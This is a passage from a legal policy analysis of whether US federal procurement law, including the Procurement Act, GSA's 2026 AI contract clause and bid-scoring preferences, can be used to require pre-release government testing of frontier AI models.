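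The Supreme Court had already distinguished buying from regulating in two cases about states. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The Court treated this as regulation because the state was punishing conduct that had little to do with its purchases. But in the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labor agreement for a harbor cleanup it was paying for, because the agency had tailored the term to that one job and wanted it finished without strikes.

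No federal statute gives a developer the right to release an untested model, so *Reich* does not forbid the example clause. The difference between *Gould* and *Boston Harbor* still matters, because judges who apply the nexus test ask a similar question: whether a term helps the government get what it is paying for or changes how a supplier behaves elsewhere. A Texas court added a related limit in 2016, when it blocked an order that made contractors report labor law violations. As Vernetti recounts, the judge thought the reporting duty punished contractors in a way that Congress had not provided for in the labor laws.

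### Vaccines and wages

President Biden relied on the broad reading in September 2021, when he ordered agencies to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Federal contractors employ roughly a fifth of American workers. In an argument like the one in *Kahn*, the government said vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would do the work more cheaply and on time.

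Most of the appeals judges who considered the order thought it went too far. The Sixth Circuit held in 2022 that a statement of purpose cannot give the president a power that appears nowhere else in the Act. Judge Britt Grant of the Eleventh Circuit agreed later that year. The Fifth Circuit worried that the same argument would let a president require contractors' employees to take vitamins and exercise three times a week. Some of these judges also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023, but Biden ended it the next month, and the court later vacated its decision as moot.

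The courts divided more evenly over the contractor minimum wage, which Biden had raised to $15 an hour. In *Bradford v. Department of Labor*, Colorado rafting outfitters who sold nothing to the government but needed federal permits to run trips on public land objected to paying it. Chief Judge Jerome Holmes (2024) wrote for the Tenth Circuit that they were unlikely to win. According to Missoula Current, he found that the wage rule regulated the supply of services and served economy and efficiency. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025 and, as Perkins Coie noted, gave no reason.

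Six months after *Bradford*, the Ninth Circuit took the narrow reading in *State of Nebraska v. Su*. Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) noted that elsewhere in the Act, Congress tells agencies how to economize in matters as specific as whether to take old furniture to a new office. He reasoned that those provisions would be pointless if the president could already order anything that seemed efficient. He then examined three provisions on how agencies make purchases, state their needs and choose among offers, and found no authority in them for a minimum wage.

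Nelson added that the rule would fail even under the broad test. The Labor Department expected it to cost contractors $1.7 billion a year and accepted that they would probably pass this on to the government. The department hoped that higher productivity and lower turnover would offset part of the cost, but it did not quantify those savings. Nelson concluded that a rule that makes purchases more expensive overall cannot count as economical. The court in *Kahn* had been more lenient on this point, as was the dissenting judge in Nelson's case.

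In February 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld the same wage order, despite its earlier ruling on vaccines. The court distinguished what an employer pays from what employees decide about their own health. Trump revoked the order the following month, which left the disagreement about the Act unresolved.

The outcome of a challenge may therefore depend on where the developer sues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California and Microsoft is based in Washington state, both within the Ninth Circuit. They could try to challenge a presidential testing mandate there, under the narrowest reading any appeals court has adopted. A supplier that objects only to the terms of one solicitation would normally have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, DC.

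### The diversity clause of 2026

Trump has since relied on the same Act. On 26 March 2026 he signed Executive Order 14398, which requires contractors to promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) notes that the scope of the statute behind the order is unsettled. The order also requires contractors to agree that compliance is "material" under the False Claims Act, which exposes them to heavy damages if they knowingly make false statements to get paid.

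University and minority business groups sued in Maryland in April. Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398* (2026) describes their claim that this last requirement has no sufficient nexus to economy and efficiency. However, Democracy Forward's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relies mainly on free speech, vagueness and the procedure agencies had followed. Judge Adam Abelson denied the injunction on 14 October. Wiessner's *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (2026) reports that he read the order as forbidding only intentional discrimination, which was already illegal. The groups' lawyers said he had also limited the order to work on the specific contract containing the clause.

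The ruling is a poor precedent for a testing term, because the judge did not need to decide what the Procurement Act allows. His reasons for leaving the clause in place also don't apply to a testing term, because a developer doesn't break federal law by releasing a model without government tests, and a successor model may be unrelated to the contract that contains the term.

### Other limits on contract terms

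Even if the president has the authority, agencies must follow several other statutes when they write the term.

Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, an agency must publish a procurement policy for comment before it takes effect if the policy would have a significant effect outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. The agency must normally wait 60 days after publication before the policy takes effect. In urgent circumstances it can put the policy into effect temporarily, but it must still take comments for at least 30 days. A testing clause for every AI contract would be a "policy" in this sense, though a term that one contracting officer writes for one purchase probably is not.

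The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency that asks ten or more people or companies for the same information to take public comments and get clearance from OMB. Democracy Forward estimated that this takes at least 90 days. It added 30 days for comments on the policy and calculated that the diversity clause, announced on 17 April, could not lawfully have taken effect before 16 August. This is an advocate's estimate, and an agency can shorten the schedule by running the two comment periods together.

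The Paperwork Reduction Act probably matters less for the example clause. OMB's regulations generally don't count product samples as information, and the government could argue that early access to a model is like a sample. The Act also applies only to requests that reach ten or more people, and few companies build frontier models, although OMB presumes that a request to most of an industry meets that threshold. A standard questionnaire about each model's training and safeguards would be much more likely to need OMB clearance.

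The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 limits what the clause can require. Agencies must seek full and open competition, and they may include restrictive conditions only as far as they need them or another law authorizes them. The Court of Federal Claims applied this rule in *MVL USA v. United States* (2025), a challenge to another Biden order based on the Procurement Act. The order required labor agreements on large federal construction projects, and the court ruled against agencies that had imposed this requirement even though their own market research showed it would reduce competition.

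The example clause could have the same effect. Neither a software firm that builds its chatbot on another company's model nor a firm that hosts a free open-weight model can promise CAISI access to the developer's next model. Either firm might offer the best product for answering questions about disability benefits, and the agency would have to explain why it needed to exclude that firm.

A 1994 law also tells agencies to prefer commercial products and services, and under the FAR the terms for those purchases should follow customary commercial practice as far as possible. An agency can depart from that practice only with a reason and internal approval. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) describes a new OMB memorandum that pushes agencies toward commercial purchases. The government began formal rulemaking on a rewrite of the FAR in June 2026 (Law360, *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions,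 Contract Terminations*), and a second round of proposed rules includes the part on commercial buying.

Private customers test software before accepting it, and some get previews of unreleased models. But a requirement that the supplier send its next product to a third party would be unusual, and letting one customer control when others can buy that product would be even more so. The government could cite the early access that five developers already give CAISI as evidence of customary practice, but those agreements are with a government tester, so they are weak evidence about ordinary commercial sales.

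A bidder can protest an unlawful term before offers are due. The developers most affected by a testing clause may not have that option, because many sell through other firms. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), Percipient.ai, which makes AI for analyzing images, complained that the government had ignored the preference for commercial products. The Federal Circuit held that a company that hopes only to be a subcontractor cannot bring this kind of case.

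### Class deviations and other transactions

One faster route is a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the FAR for a whole group of contracts without waiting for a new regulation. The government used deviations to introduce the diversity clause. On 17 April the FAR Council, the small group of agencies that manages the regulation, supplied the wording and told agencies to adopt it within days. Agencies also had to try to add it to existing contracts by 24 July. If a contractor refused, the contracting officer was to consider ending the contract, according to National Law Review (2026). The council said it intended to go through notice and comment later.

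Nineteen states and Washington, DC, which hold hundreds of federal contracts, are challenging this shortcut in *Maryland v. Hegseth*. According to National Law Review's *Federal Contractor DEI Ban Under Fire Again* (2026), they argue that the FAR lets agencies deviate from it only "when necessary to meet the specific needs" of an individual agency, which excludes a new policy for the whole government. They also argue that the council may coordinate the FAR but cannot order agencies to deviate from it. The government has moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the order is consistent with settled law (Law360, *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*). The suit was still pending in mid-October.

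The states have the better argument on the text of the rule, at least for a clause that reads the same in every agency. But until a court agrees, a deviation could put the example clause into thousands of contracts before anyone outside the government has commented. Tillipman expects AI policy to take effect this way, through deviations and interim guidance that precede regulations.

An "other transaction" is an agreement that is legally not a procurement contract, so the FAR and most procurement statutes don't apply. Congress has authorized certain agencies to use these agreements for research and prototypes. The Department of Defense can also use them to move from a successful prototype to production, and in 2025 it used a prototype agreement to buy up to $200 million of work from OpenAI. Most civilian agencies, including the one that pays disability benefits in the earlier example, don't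 have the authority to use other transactions.

| Limit | Class deviation | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement Act and its nexus test | Still applies if the term rests on a presidential order under the Act | Largely irrelevant, but the agency needs its own power from Congress |
| Notice and comment | Agencies skip it at first; the states say this is illegal | Normally does not apply |
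| Competition in Contracting Act | Still applies | Does not apply, though the Department of Defense must seek competition where practicable |
| Customary commercial terms | Can change the FAR's rules but not the statute behind them | Does not apply |
| Paperwork clearance | Still applies | Can still apply |

An other transaction is therefore the much safer tool for a testing term. The Department of Defense could even make the early test the project, and pay a developer to let experts examine an unreleased model in a classified laboratory. But the developer has to agree to the price and terms, and the agreement binds nobody else.

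### The example clause: testing the model on order

The government has strong legal authority to test what it is buying. An agency that needs a reliable chatbot can require bidders to submit their products for testing, and it can ask CAISI to run the tests. Even under the Ninth Circuit's reading, Congress has told agencies to state their needs and choose the most advantageous offer. OMB already expects agencies to do this kind of testing where practicable.

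The connection is looser for some tests CAISI would like to run. Whether a model with its safeguards removed can hack into a bank has little bearing on how well it explains benefit rules. The government can reply that it will connect the model to its own networks, where an attacker might take control of it, so the agency should know what the model could do there. That seems a reasonable security requirement if the agency actually plans to connect it.

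The agency also needs a reason to test the model 30 days before commercial release. If it wants to use the model on launch day, early testing is part of accepting the product. If it plans to start six months later, it could run the same tests after the launch, and a bidder could fairly ask why it needs them sooner.

### Testing the successor

Under the access version, CAISI tests a model that the agency has not ordered. The government's best reply is to write the contract to cover the current model and every replacement during its term, which would make the successor part of the purchase. Many AI services already move their customers to newer models over time. This approach works well for updates the agency will receive, but badly if the next model is a specialized cyber tool that the benefits agency will never use.

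The government could argue instead that every powerful new model threatens its computers, whoever uses it, and that early warning would let agencies repair their systems and avoid expensive breaches. The danger is real, but it doesn't depend on the contract, because a model from a company that sells nothing to the government can be used to attack the same computers. The purchase is only a convenient way to reach some of the companies, a use of contracts that troubled the judges in the vaccine cases. The government's answer is *Kahn*, in which Carter could ask the government's own suppliers to help curb inflation even though companies without federal contracts also contributed to it.

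A careful agency would support that answer with figures. Suppose CAISI spends $2 million testing a new model early, and 15 agencies can then each skip $300,000 of their own security testing. The government saves $4.5 million and comes out $2.5 million ahead, minus any increase in the supplier's prices. These numbers are invented, but such a record would meet Nelson's objection to the wage rule. It would not be enough under his narrow reading, in which a saving alone gives the president no authority.

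The agency can avoid much of this trouble by buying early access as a separate item with its own price. It would then be paying for information the government wants, rather than attaching a condition to a chatbot purchase, and the dispute would be about whether the agency has the money and the mission to buy that information. CAISI or a defense agency could justify the purchase far more easily than a benefits office could.

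### Holding the release

The hold version has the weakest link to procurement. Access gives the government information, whereas a hold delays the new model for the developer's other customers, who have no part in the contract. A hospital or a bank would have to wait because a benefits agency had bought the old model. Imposing a hold is close to the conduct that the courts called regulation in *Gould* and *Reich*.

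The government could point out that private buyers sometimes pay for exclusivity, and that a developer can refuse the contract. The second point has some force under *Kahn*. But a company usually buys exclusivity to gain an advantage over its rivals, and the benefits agency has no rivals. The hold is meant to protect the public from a dangerous release, a purpose that fits awkwardly under a statute about economical purchasing, though it would suit a law on AI safety.

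The lack of a time limit makes the clause harder to defend. A month's delay to a leading model could cost the developer more than the contract is worth, so bidders would raise their prices or not bid. An agency would struggle to show either that the clause saves money or that its needs justify the lost competition. A fixed hold of a few days, for a model that the government will use at launch, would be easier to defend. For anything broader, a president would have to argue that a 1949 law, which Congress wrote to improve federal purchasing, also grants control over the AI market.

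A single agency could put the access version of the clause into one solicitation without a presidential order, so the dispute over section 121(a) might never arise. The agency would still have to satisfy the competition and commercial rules. If the White House ordered every agency to use the clause, the Procurement Act and the notice requirement would apply as well.

### What an act of Congress would change

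Congress could remove most of these problems with a short statute. If it required AI suppliers to give CAISI their next model 30 days before release, nobody would need to prove a nexus. The competition law already allows restrictive conditions that another law authorizes, and there would be little basis for a major questions challenge. Congress could also exempt the clause from paperwork clearance, limit any hold, and specify what happens when a reseller doesn't control the model.

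The federal government has used procurement to shape the wider market before. Tillipman cites Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to build accessible products for everyone than to keep a separate federal version. Early access for CAISI would affect other users even more directly, because the model CAISI tests is the one they will use.

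Congress can also stop a president from putting a testing term in federal contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* notes that Congress could amend the Procurement Act to limit presidents to housekeeping matters, or forbid a particular contract term. Congress forbade one in the defense authorization act for 2012, which barred defense agencies from making contractors disclose their political contributions. Opponents of pre-release testing could ask for a similar ban.

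A purchasing statute would not settle the constitutional objections and would not cover companies that do not want federal business. If Congress were willing to require testing, it could regulate every developer directly under its power over interstate commerce.

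## The General Services Administration's AI clause

GSA wrote its own contract term on AI without waiting for a statute. Clause 552.239-7001 of the GSAR, its supplement to the common federal purchasing rules, took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause gives agencies a right to test the LLMs they buy and requires vendors to try to give them access to a replacement before the old model is withdrawn. But GSA wrote it mainly to protect the government's data and services, so it does little about unreleased models.

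### Three versions in seven months

GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large group of standing contracts from which agencies across the government order products on agreed terms. GSA updates these contracts together in a "refresh", so a new clause can reach every supplier on the schedule at about the same time. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that GSA took comments through the refresh process instead of traditional rulemaking and allowed very little time to respond. Vendors at first had two weeks, but GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and delayed the rollout.

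GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Jenner & Block, in *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), read this as covering both the AI a company delivered and the AI it used to do the work. On that reading, the clause could have covered an engineering firm whose staff used a chatbot to draft a report for an agency. GSA also wanted a license to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

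The second draft, dated 17 June, covered only contracts in which an LLM would process government data. GSA narrowed the license and added vendor protections, such as written notice and a chance to fix a problem before an agency could terminate the contract for cause. In its Federal Register notice, GSA left open whether a class deviation or formal rulemaking would come next. It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments over the summer.

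GSA published the final text on 28 September in an update to *RGO-2026-01* (2026), a memo that lists the agency's deviations from its own acquisition rules. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it in new contracts from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts, Will reported in FedScoop (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). GSA planned to include the clause in the next refresh of the schedule, on 6 November. It has promised formal rulemaking with another round of comments but has given no dates. The states' legal objection to government-wide deviations is weaker here because GSA is changing its own regulation for its own contracts.

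### What the clause covers

The clause applies to purchases that meet two conditions, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government must be buying an LLM or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, such as a chatbot, an agent or a document tool. Government data must also go into the LLM or come out of it. The benefits agency's chatbot qualifies because the public's questions go in and the agency's answers come out.

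GSA made the clause "self-deleting". It stays in the printed contract but has no effect if the vendor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems. The same is true if a product has LLM features that the government does not require, open or use for its data. The clause also does not cover other kinds of AI, so it probably would not apply to the model that FEMA used to assess storm damage or to software that designs proteins.

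Only GSA's contracts carry the clause, as PilieroMazza (2026) noted of the June draft, but other agencies also order through GSA's schedule and its other government-wide contracts. The clause does not govern agreements that the Department of Defense makes directly with a developer, such as its prototype agreement with OpenAI.

Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service and other commercial agreements, including "click-wrap" terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. This could matter a lot for testing, because a developer's usage policy may forbid customers from trying to get around a model's safeguards, which testers must do to find out whether the safeguards work. Under the clause, a vendor could not easily use such a policy to block a test that the clause allows.

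Much of the rest of the clause deals with data. At the end of a contract, the vendor must permanently delete the government's data and anything it built for the government, including the weights of models it fine-tuned, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers, describes this requirement. GSA also defined "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or what its priorities are. An agency's test questions would probably qualify, since they show what the agency is worried about. That would help a tester who does not want the vendor to study the questions before the next round of testing.

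### The right to run tests

The final clause, which Will quotes, lets the government run "automated assessments" of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government wants to examine. Because the list is open-ended, an agency could test how good a model is at hacking without arguing about whether hacking belongs under "safety". The right belongs to the government in general, so an agency could presumably ask CAISI to run the tests under CAISI's memorandum with GSA.

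OMB had already told agencies to secure access and time for their evaluations, and GSA's clause makes this a contractual obligation for the vendor. Under paragraph (j), as Zava describes it, the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and the vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces. For the benefits agency, the deployed system is the right thing to test because the software firm has added its own instructions to the model and may have connected it to the agency's records. The chatbot may therefore behave differently from the plain model in a demonstration.

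This right is less useful to a tester looking for dangerous capabilities, because the deployed chatbot has its safeguards on and the right does not cover versions with reduced safeguards.

The word "automated" is also awkward. In an automated assessment, a program sends the model a large set of prompts and scores the answers. Specialists who spend a week trying to get a model to produce a working exploit are testing it manually, so a vendor could argue that the clause does not oblige it to help them.

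Paragraph (f) adds a requirement for agents, which are systems that carry out several steps without a person directing each one. The vendor must provide a summary of the agent's intermediate actions, choices between models and sources consulted, as far as the system performs and records them. An agency could use the summary to find the step at which an agent went wrong. The summary gives no access to weights or activations, and GSA warns that it is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A vendor that cannot produce the summary when it wins the contract may develop the feature on a best-effort basis and offer an alternative in the meantime.

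### Notice when a model gets worse

A vendor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's answers less truthful, degrades its performance, weakens its safeguards or materially increases its bias. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it, and any harm it found. An agency may therefore see some of the vendor's test results, which is more than a model card normally includes about a small update.

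The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change. Suppose the developer updates its model on 3 March 2028, and the software firm finds on 20 March that the chatbot now gives out claimants' private details more easily. The firm has until 27 March to tell the agency. By then the public will have been using the updated version for 24 days. Vendors that rarely test will identify few changes, so the duty is hardest on those that check their products carefully.

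A more serious gap for national security is that these triggers cover only ways a model can get worse, so they miss the improvements in hacking ability that worry officials. If an update doubled a model's success rate at breaking into networks but left its safeguards and everyday performance unchanged, this paragraph would not require the vendor to report it.

### Access to the successor

Paragraph (i) is the closest to the example clause and uses the same number of days. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, a vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the successor alongside the old model, with documentation, for at least 30 calendar days. The minimum for minor versions is 15 days.

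But under GSA's clause the vendor counts those days back from when the old model is retired, whereas under the example clause the count runs back from when the new one is released. Suppose an agency buys directly from a developer that releases a successor on 1 May 2028 and retires the old model on 1 September. Under GSA's clause, the agency should have access by 2 August, three months after the successor's release. Under the access version of the example clause, CAISI would have had access by 1 April.

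The two dates can coincide. If the developer moved every customer to the new model on 1 May and turned off the old one the same day, GSA's 30 days would begin on 1 April, a month before anyone else could use the new model. The clause would then give GSA pre-release access, though the agency was apparently only trying to prevent disruption. The developer can easily avoid this by keeping the old model running for a month after the launch, and commercial customers want that overlap anyway. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. It gave them 61 days' notice, about twice GSA's longer window, and did so independently of the clause.

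The "reasonable efforts" standard also allows a vendor to fail without breaching the contract. If a vendor moved up its launch date because a rival had just released a better model, it might argue that giving the agency a full month was not reasonable.

Agencies that buy through another firm get still less. When an outside provider controls the retirement date, the vendor only has to notify the agency within five business days of learning of the retirement and make best efforts to provide the successor "as soon as it becomes available". This applies to the benefits agency, because its software firm uses another company's model. Such a firm usually gets the successor when the developer releases it, so the agency will rarely have it before the public does.

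### The power to stop using a model

Under GSA's final clause, the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with the performance problems, but GSA broadened the right after hearing from industry. An agency can now suspend use of the LLM because of a bad test result, a newspaper story or an unconfirmed concern.

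The suspension covers only the government's own use. The lost revenue gives the developer a reason to fix the problem, but the clause does not require it to tell other customers or to recall the model.

The financial penalty is also modest. If the government terminates an order for cause, the vendor may have to pay to decommission the system, but only up to 25% of that order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million chatbot order. The cap does not address what else the government might claim, but it gives a fair idea of the scale GSA had in mind.

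### Which subcontractors the clause reaches

One of the hardest questions in drafting the clause was who, besides the prime contractor, must accept it. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that in June GSA wanted the clause to flow down through the whole supply chain to the LLM's developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even those with no role in the prime contract. GSA removed the definitions of those four roles from the final version, which defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. The clause flows down to such a firm if it designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors an LLM that processes that data.

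This follows an argument Nvidia made in its comments. Bruce Andrews, the company's head of external affairs, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." For a clause about protecting data, he was right, because a developer that publishes a model but never sees an agency's questions cannot leak them.

The principle works badly for pre-release testing, because the dangers of a new model come from what its developer has built. If the developer of the chatbot's model runs it on its own machines, the developer handles the public's questions and the clause can apply to it. If the software firm instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer handles no data and has no obligations under the clause. The same may be true when a cloud company hosts a commercial model without letting the developer see customers' data. And a model that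 is still in the laboratory has not handled any government data.

The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, collect their attestations, and report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. A small software firm can ask a frontier developer for an attestation, but it has little power to insist on one.

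The Energy Department's 2026 clause on unbiased AI went further. It made compliance "material" to award and payment, the kind of wording OMB had asked for in M-26-04, and this exposes contractors to the same False Claims Act risk as the diversity clause. It also applied to subcontractors at all tiers, so a developer with a subcontract had to comply even if it was three contracts below the agency.

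GSA moved the other way in 2026, cutting back both its language on unbiased AI and the reach of its flowdown. The Energy Department's clause is no closer than GSA's to the subject of pre-release testing, since a model's political slant has little to do with what a hacker could do with it. But it is the better precedent for reaching a developer that sells through other firms and for making a broken promise expensive.

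### What the comments changed

The changes between drafts give some evidence of how much vendors can get from the government by objecting together. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that the Coalition's members account for a significant share of sales through GSA's contracts. By June, those members had gotten much of what they wanted. GSA had narrowed the license, confirmed that vendors keep their intellectual property, and moved toward judging foreign-owned AI by its risk. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed this last change.

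GSA made further concessions after the summer comments. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) complained that nobody could tell when an LLM had "processed" government data, and GSA responded by listing product types and adding a test of whether the LLM is a material feature. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA then stopped requiring prime contractors to pass the foreign-control rules down to the makers of fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights. This exception does not cover open-weight models.

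GSA also dropped most of its language on "unbiased AI principles". The June draft had barred vendors from building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model. The final clause requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to have the LLM prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman welcomed the changes, which she thought reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and as a contract term (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Vendors must still supply documents and testing methods related to those principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could use "unsolicited ideological content" as a reason to reject a vendor whose views they disliked.

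The testing terms survived two rounds of comments almost unchanged, and the right to suspend use became stronger. The March draft already had provisions on evaluation, notice of changes and access, which LexBlog (2026) analyzed at the time. Vendors may have had little reason to oppose these terms, since a customer that pays for a chatbot can send it difficult questions with or without a clause, and nobody expects a customer to keep using a product it distrusts.

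Vendors had much more success opposing terms that covered more than the product being sold, such as the rules for their internal tools and the duties of developers who never handled government data. The example clause is one of these terms because it concerns a model the agency has not bought. Based on this record, vendors would fight it much harder than they fought automated assessments.

This evidence is only suggestive. GSA may have asked for more in March than it expected to get. Industry was also not the only critic. Civil liberties groups attacked the language on bias, and Tillipman proposed a test that closely resembles the final definition of government usage context. Nor did vendors get everything they wanted. GSA went ahead with the rule after Palantir asked it to withdraw it, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, still saw terms in the final text that could keep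 technology companies out of the federal market. A company that objects to a clause may well sign it later, so the comments are a poor guide to which terms would make a developer give up federal sales.

### GSA's clause beside the example clause

| | GSA's clause | Example clause |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | The LLM the agency is using, as configured for its users; sometimes its successor | The supplier's next model, even if the agency never orders it |
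| Timing | During the contract; for a successor, usually 30 or 15 days before the old model retires | From 30 days before commercial release |
| Tester | The government, normally the agency that bought the product | CAISI |
| Does the public release wait? | No | Access version: no. Hold version: yes, until the tests end |

GSA could create the access version by amending its existing clause. It could keep the 30-day period and the rule that the clause overrides a vendor's own terms. The main change would be to paragraph (i), where one new sentence might read: "At least 30 calendar days before commercially releasing any new model, the contractor must give CAISI access to that model." The deadline would then depend on when the new model is released, not when the old one is retired. The new sentence would also cover models that will never replace anything the agency uses, remove "reasonable efforts",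 and name CAISI as the recipient.

Other parts of the clause would then need to change. Under the current self-deletion rule, a vendor could argue that the new duty lapses for an unreleased model because it processes no government data. GSA would have to apply the duty to any company that sells the government an LLM, whatever the company's next model is for. Paragraph (j) would have to cover models that have not yet been deployed or configured for anyone. It would also have to allow manual testing and, if CAISI is to measure what a model can do without its refusals, require a version with reduced safeguards.

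The flowdown would need the largest revision. Many agencies buy models inside another firm's product, so a duty that binds only prime contractors would miss many of the developers that matter. GSA would have to restore something like its June definition of an LLM developer and apply the new sentence to every company that fits it, whether or not the company sees government data. It would also have to remove the exception for outside providers, or the firm selling the product could satisfy the clause by forwarding an email about the launch. Vendors persuaded GSA to delete the June definition only a few months ago, and the promised rulemaking would give them another chance to object.

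For the hold version, GSA would need to add a sentence forbidding commercial release until CAISI reports that it has finished testing. The existing right to suspend use lets the government act on a bad result, but it covers only an agency's own use. Changing "use" to "release" would give the government control over what the developer may sell to everyone else.

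## How a buyer's preference becomes a condition of selling

An agency can encourage early testing without any change to GSA's clause by preferring bidders whose models have already been through government tests. In June 2026, three weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Tillipman argued that such preferences could make the order's voluntary framework compulsory for every company that wants federal business.

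Her argument starts with the developers, who already sell to the government and want to sell more. An agency can buy a competitor's model without having the power to license theirs. Contractors lobby, protest and sue over terms they dislike, she writes, but they rarely give up the customer. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly warned its clients that voluntary frameworks tend to become a general standard of care once most of an industry has joined. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* told corporate technology chiefs that companies with federal contracts might face testing as an unofficial requirement. These were all predictions, and none cited a solicitation that already rewarded pre-release testing.

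### Statute, executive policy and individual purchases

Tillipman describes three ways a voluntary framework can become a requirement, each less formal and harder to see than the one before. In the first, Congress would pass a purchasing law, as it did for accessible technology. The law would be public, and bidders could read the standard.

The White House could also act alone. A president signs an order, OMB turns it into instructions for agencies, and the agencies write clauses, often through class deviations. The July 2025 order on "woke AI" followed this process, and the Energy Department had a matching clause within eleven months.

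The least formal route is through individual purchases and needs no new rule. A contracting officer can make participation in government testing one of the criteria for a single solicitation. The officer can also consider participation, if it bears on matters such as security, when deciding whether the winning company is "responsible", meaning able and reliable enough to do the work. And a prime contractor can ask its suppliers to take part. The technology leaders who stopped the signing ceremony in May 2026 had only one document to oppose. Tillipman expects them to have much less influence over thousands of separate solicitations and contracts.

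### How ten points can decide an award

A preference can enter a purchase as a floor or a discriminator. A floor is a pass-or-fail condition that a bidder must meet to win, while a discriminator only improves a bidder's rating. Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example scores two chatbots out of 100 and reserves 10 points for models that the government tested before release. The figures are invented.

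| | Points available | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the agency's questions | 40 | 33 | 36 |
| Protection of the agency's data | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Price (A bids $2 million, B bids $1.8 million) | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Government testing before release | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **86** | **82** |

Firm B has the more accurate chatbot and the lower price. It leads by six points before testing is counted but loses by four overall. If the agency had reserved only five points for testing, Firm B would have won by 82 to 81. If the agency had set a minimum for testing, Firm B would have been eliminated before anyone compared the chatbots.

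The agency pays $200,000 more for a chatbot that makes slightly more mistakes. That may be a sensible trade if the early tests make the product safer for the agency, but it's a poor one if they only measured whether the model could attack a bank. The trade is harder to see at the many agencies that rate bids in words such as "good" and "outstanding" instead of points, because an evaluator can raise Firm A's security rating for the tests without having to say how much money the higher rating was worth.

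A discriminator is easier to defend under the competition law than a floor, because a bidder without the credential can still win by being much better or much cheaper. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often the more powerful tool at first, since it changes what companies do before anyone announces a mandate. Once nearly every bidder has the credential, an agency excludes few of them by making it a floor.

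Timing makes this credential unusually strong. A firm that lacks a security certificate can normally get one, but a developer cannot arrange pre-release testing for a model that is already on sale. In the earlier timeline, the developer released its model in March and the agency published its solicitation in May, so the developer would have had to decide on testing in February, before it knew which agencies would award the points. Even a small bonus could therefore affect launches if developers expected solicitations to offer it often.

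The agency could write the access version of the example clause into its scoring, with full points for 30 days of access and fewer for a shorter period. For the hold version, it could give points to developers that waited for the results. A developer that declined either one would lose points but break no promise, so the government would have nothing to enforce.

### Cloud security: FedRAMP

Tillipman relies on three precedents. The best known is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which checks the security of cloud services (software and computing power that customers use over the internet on a provider's machines). It began on 8 December 2011 with an OMB memorandum from the federal chief information officer, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011). Accredited outside companies assess a provider's security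 against a common standard, and agencies can reuse the result.

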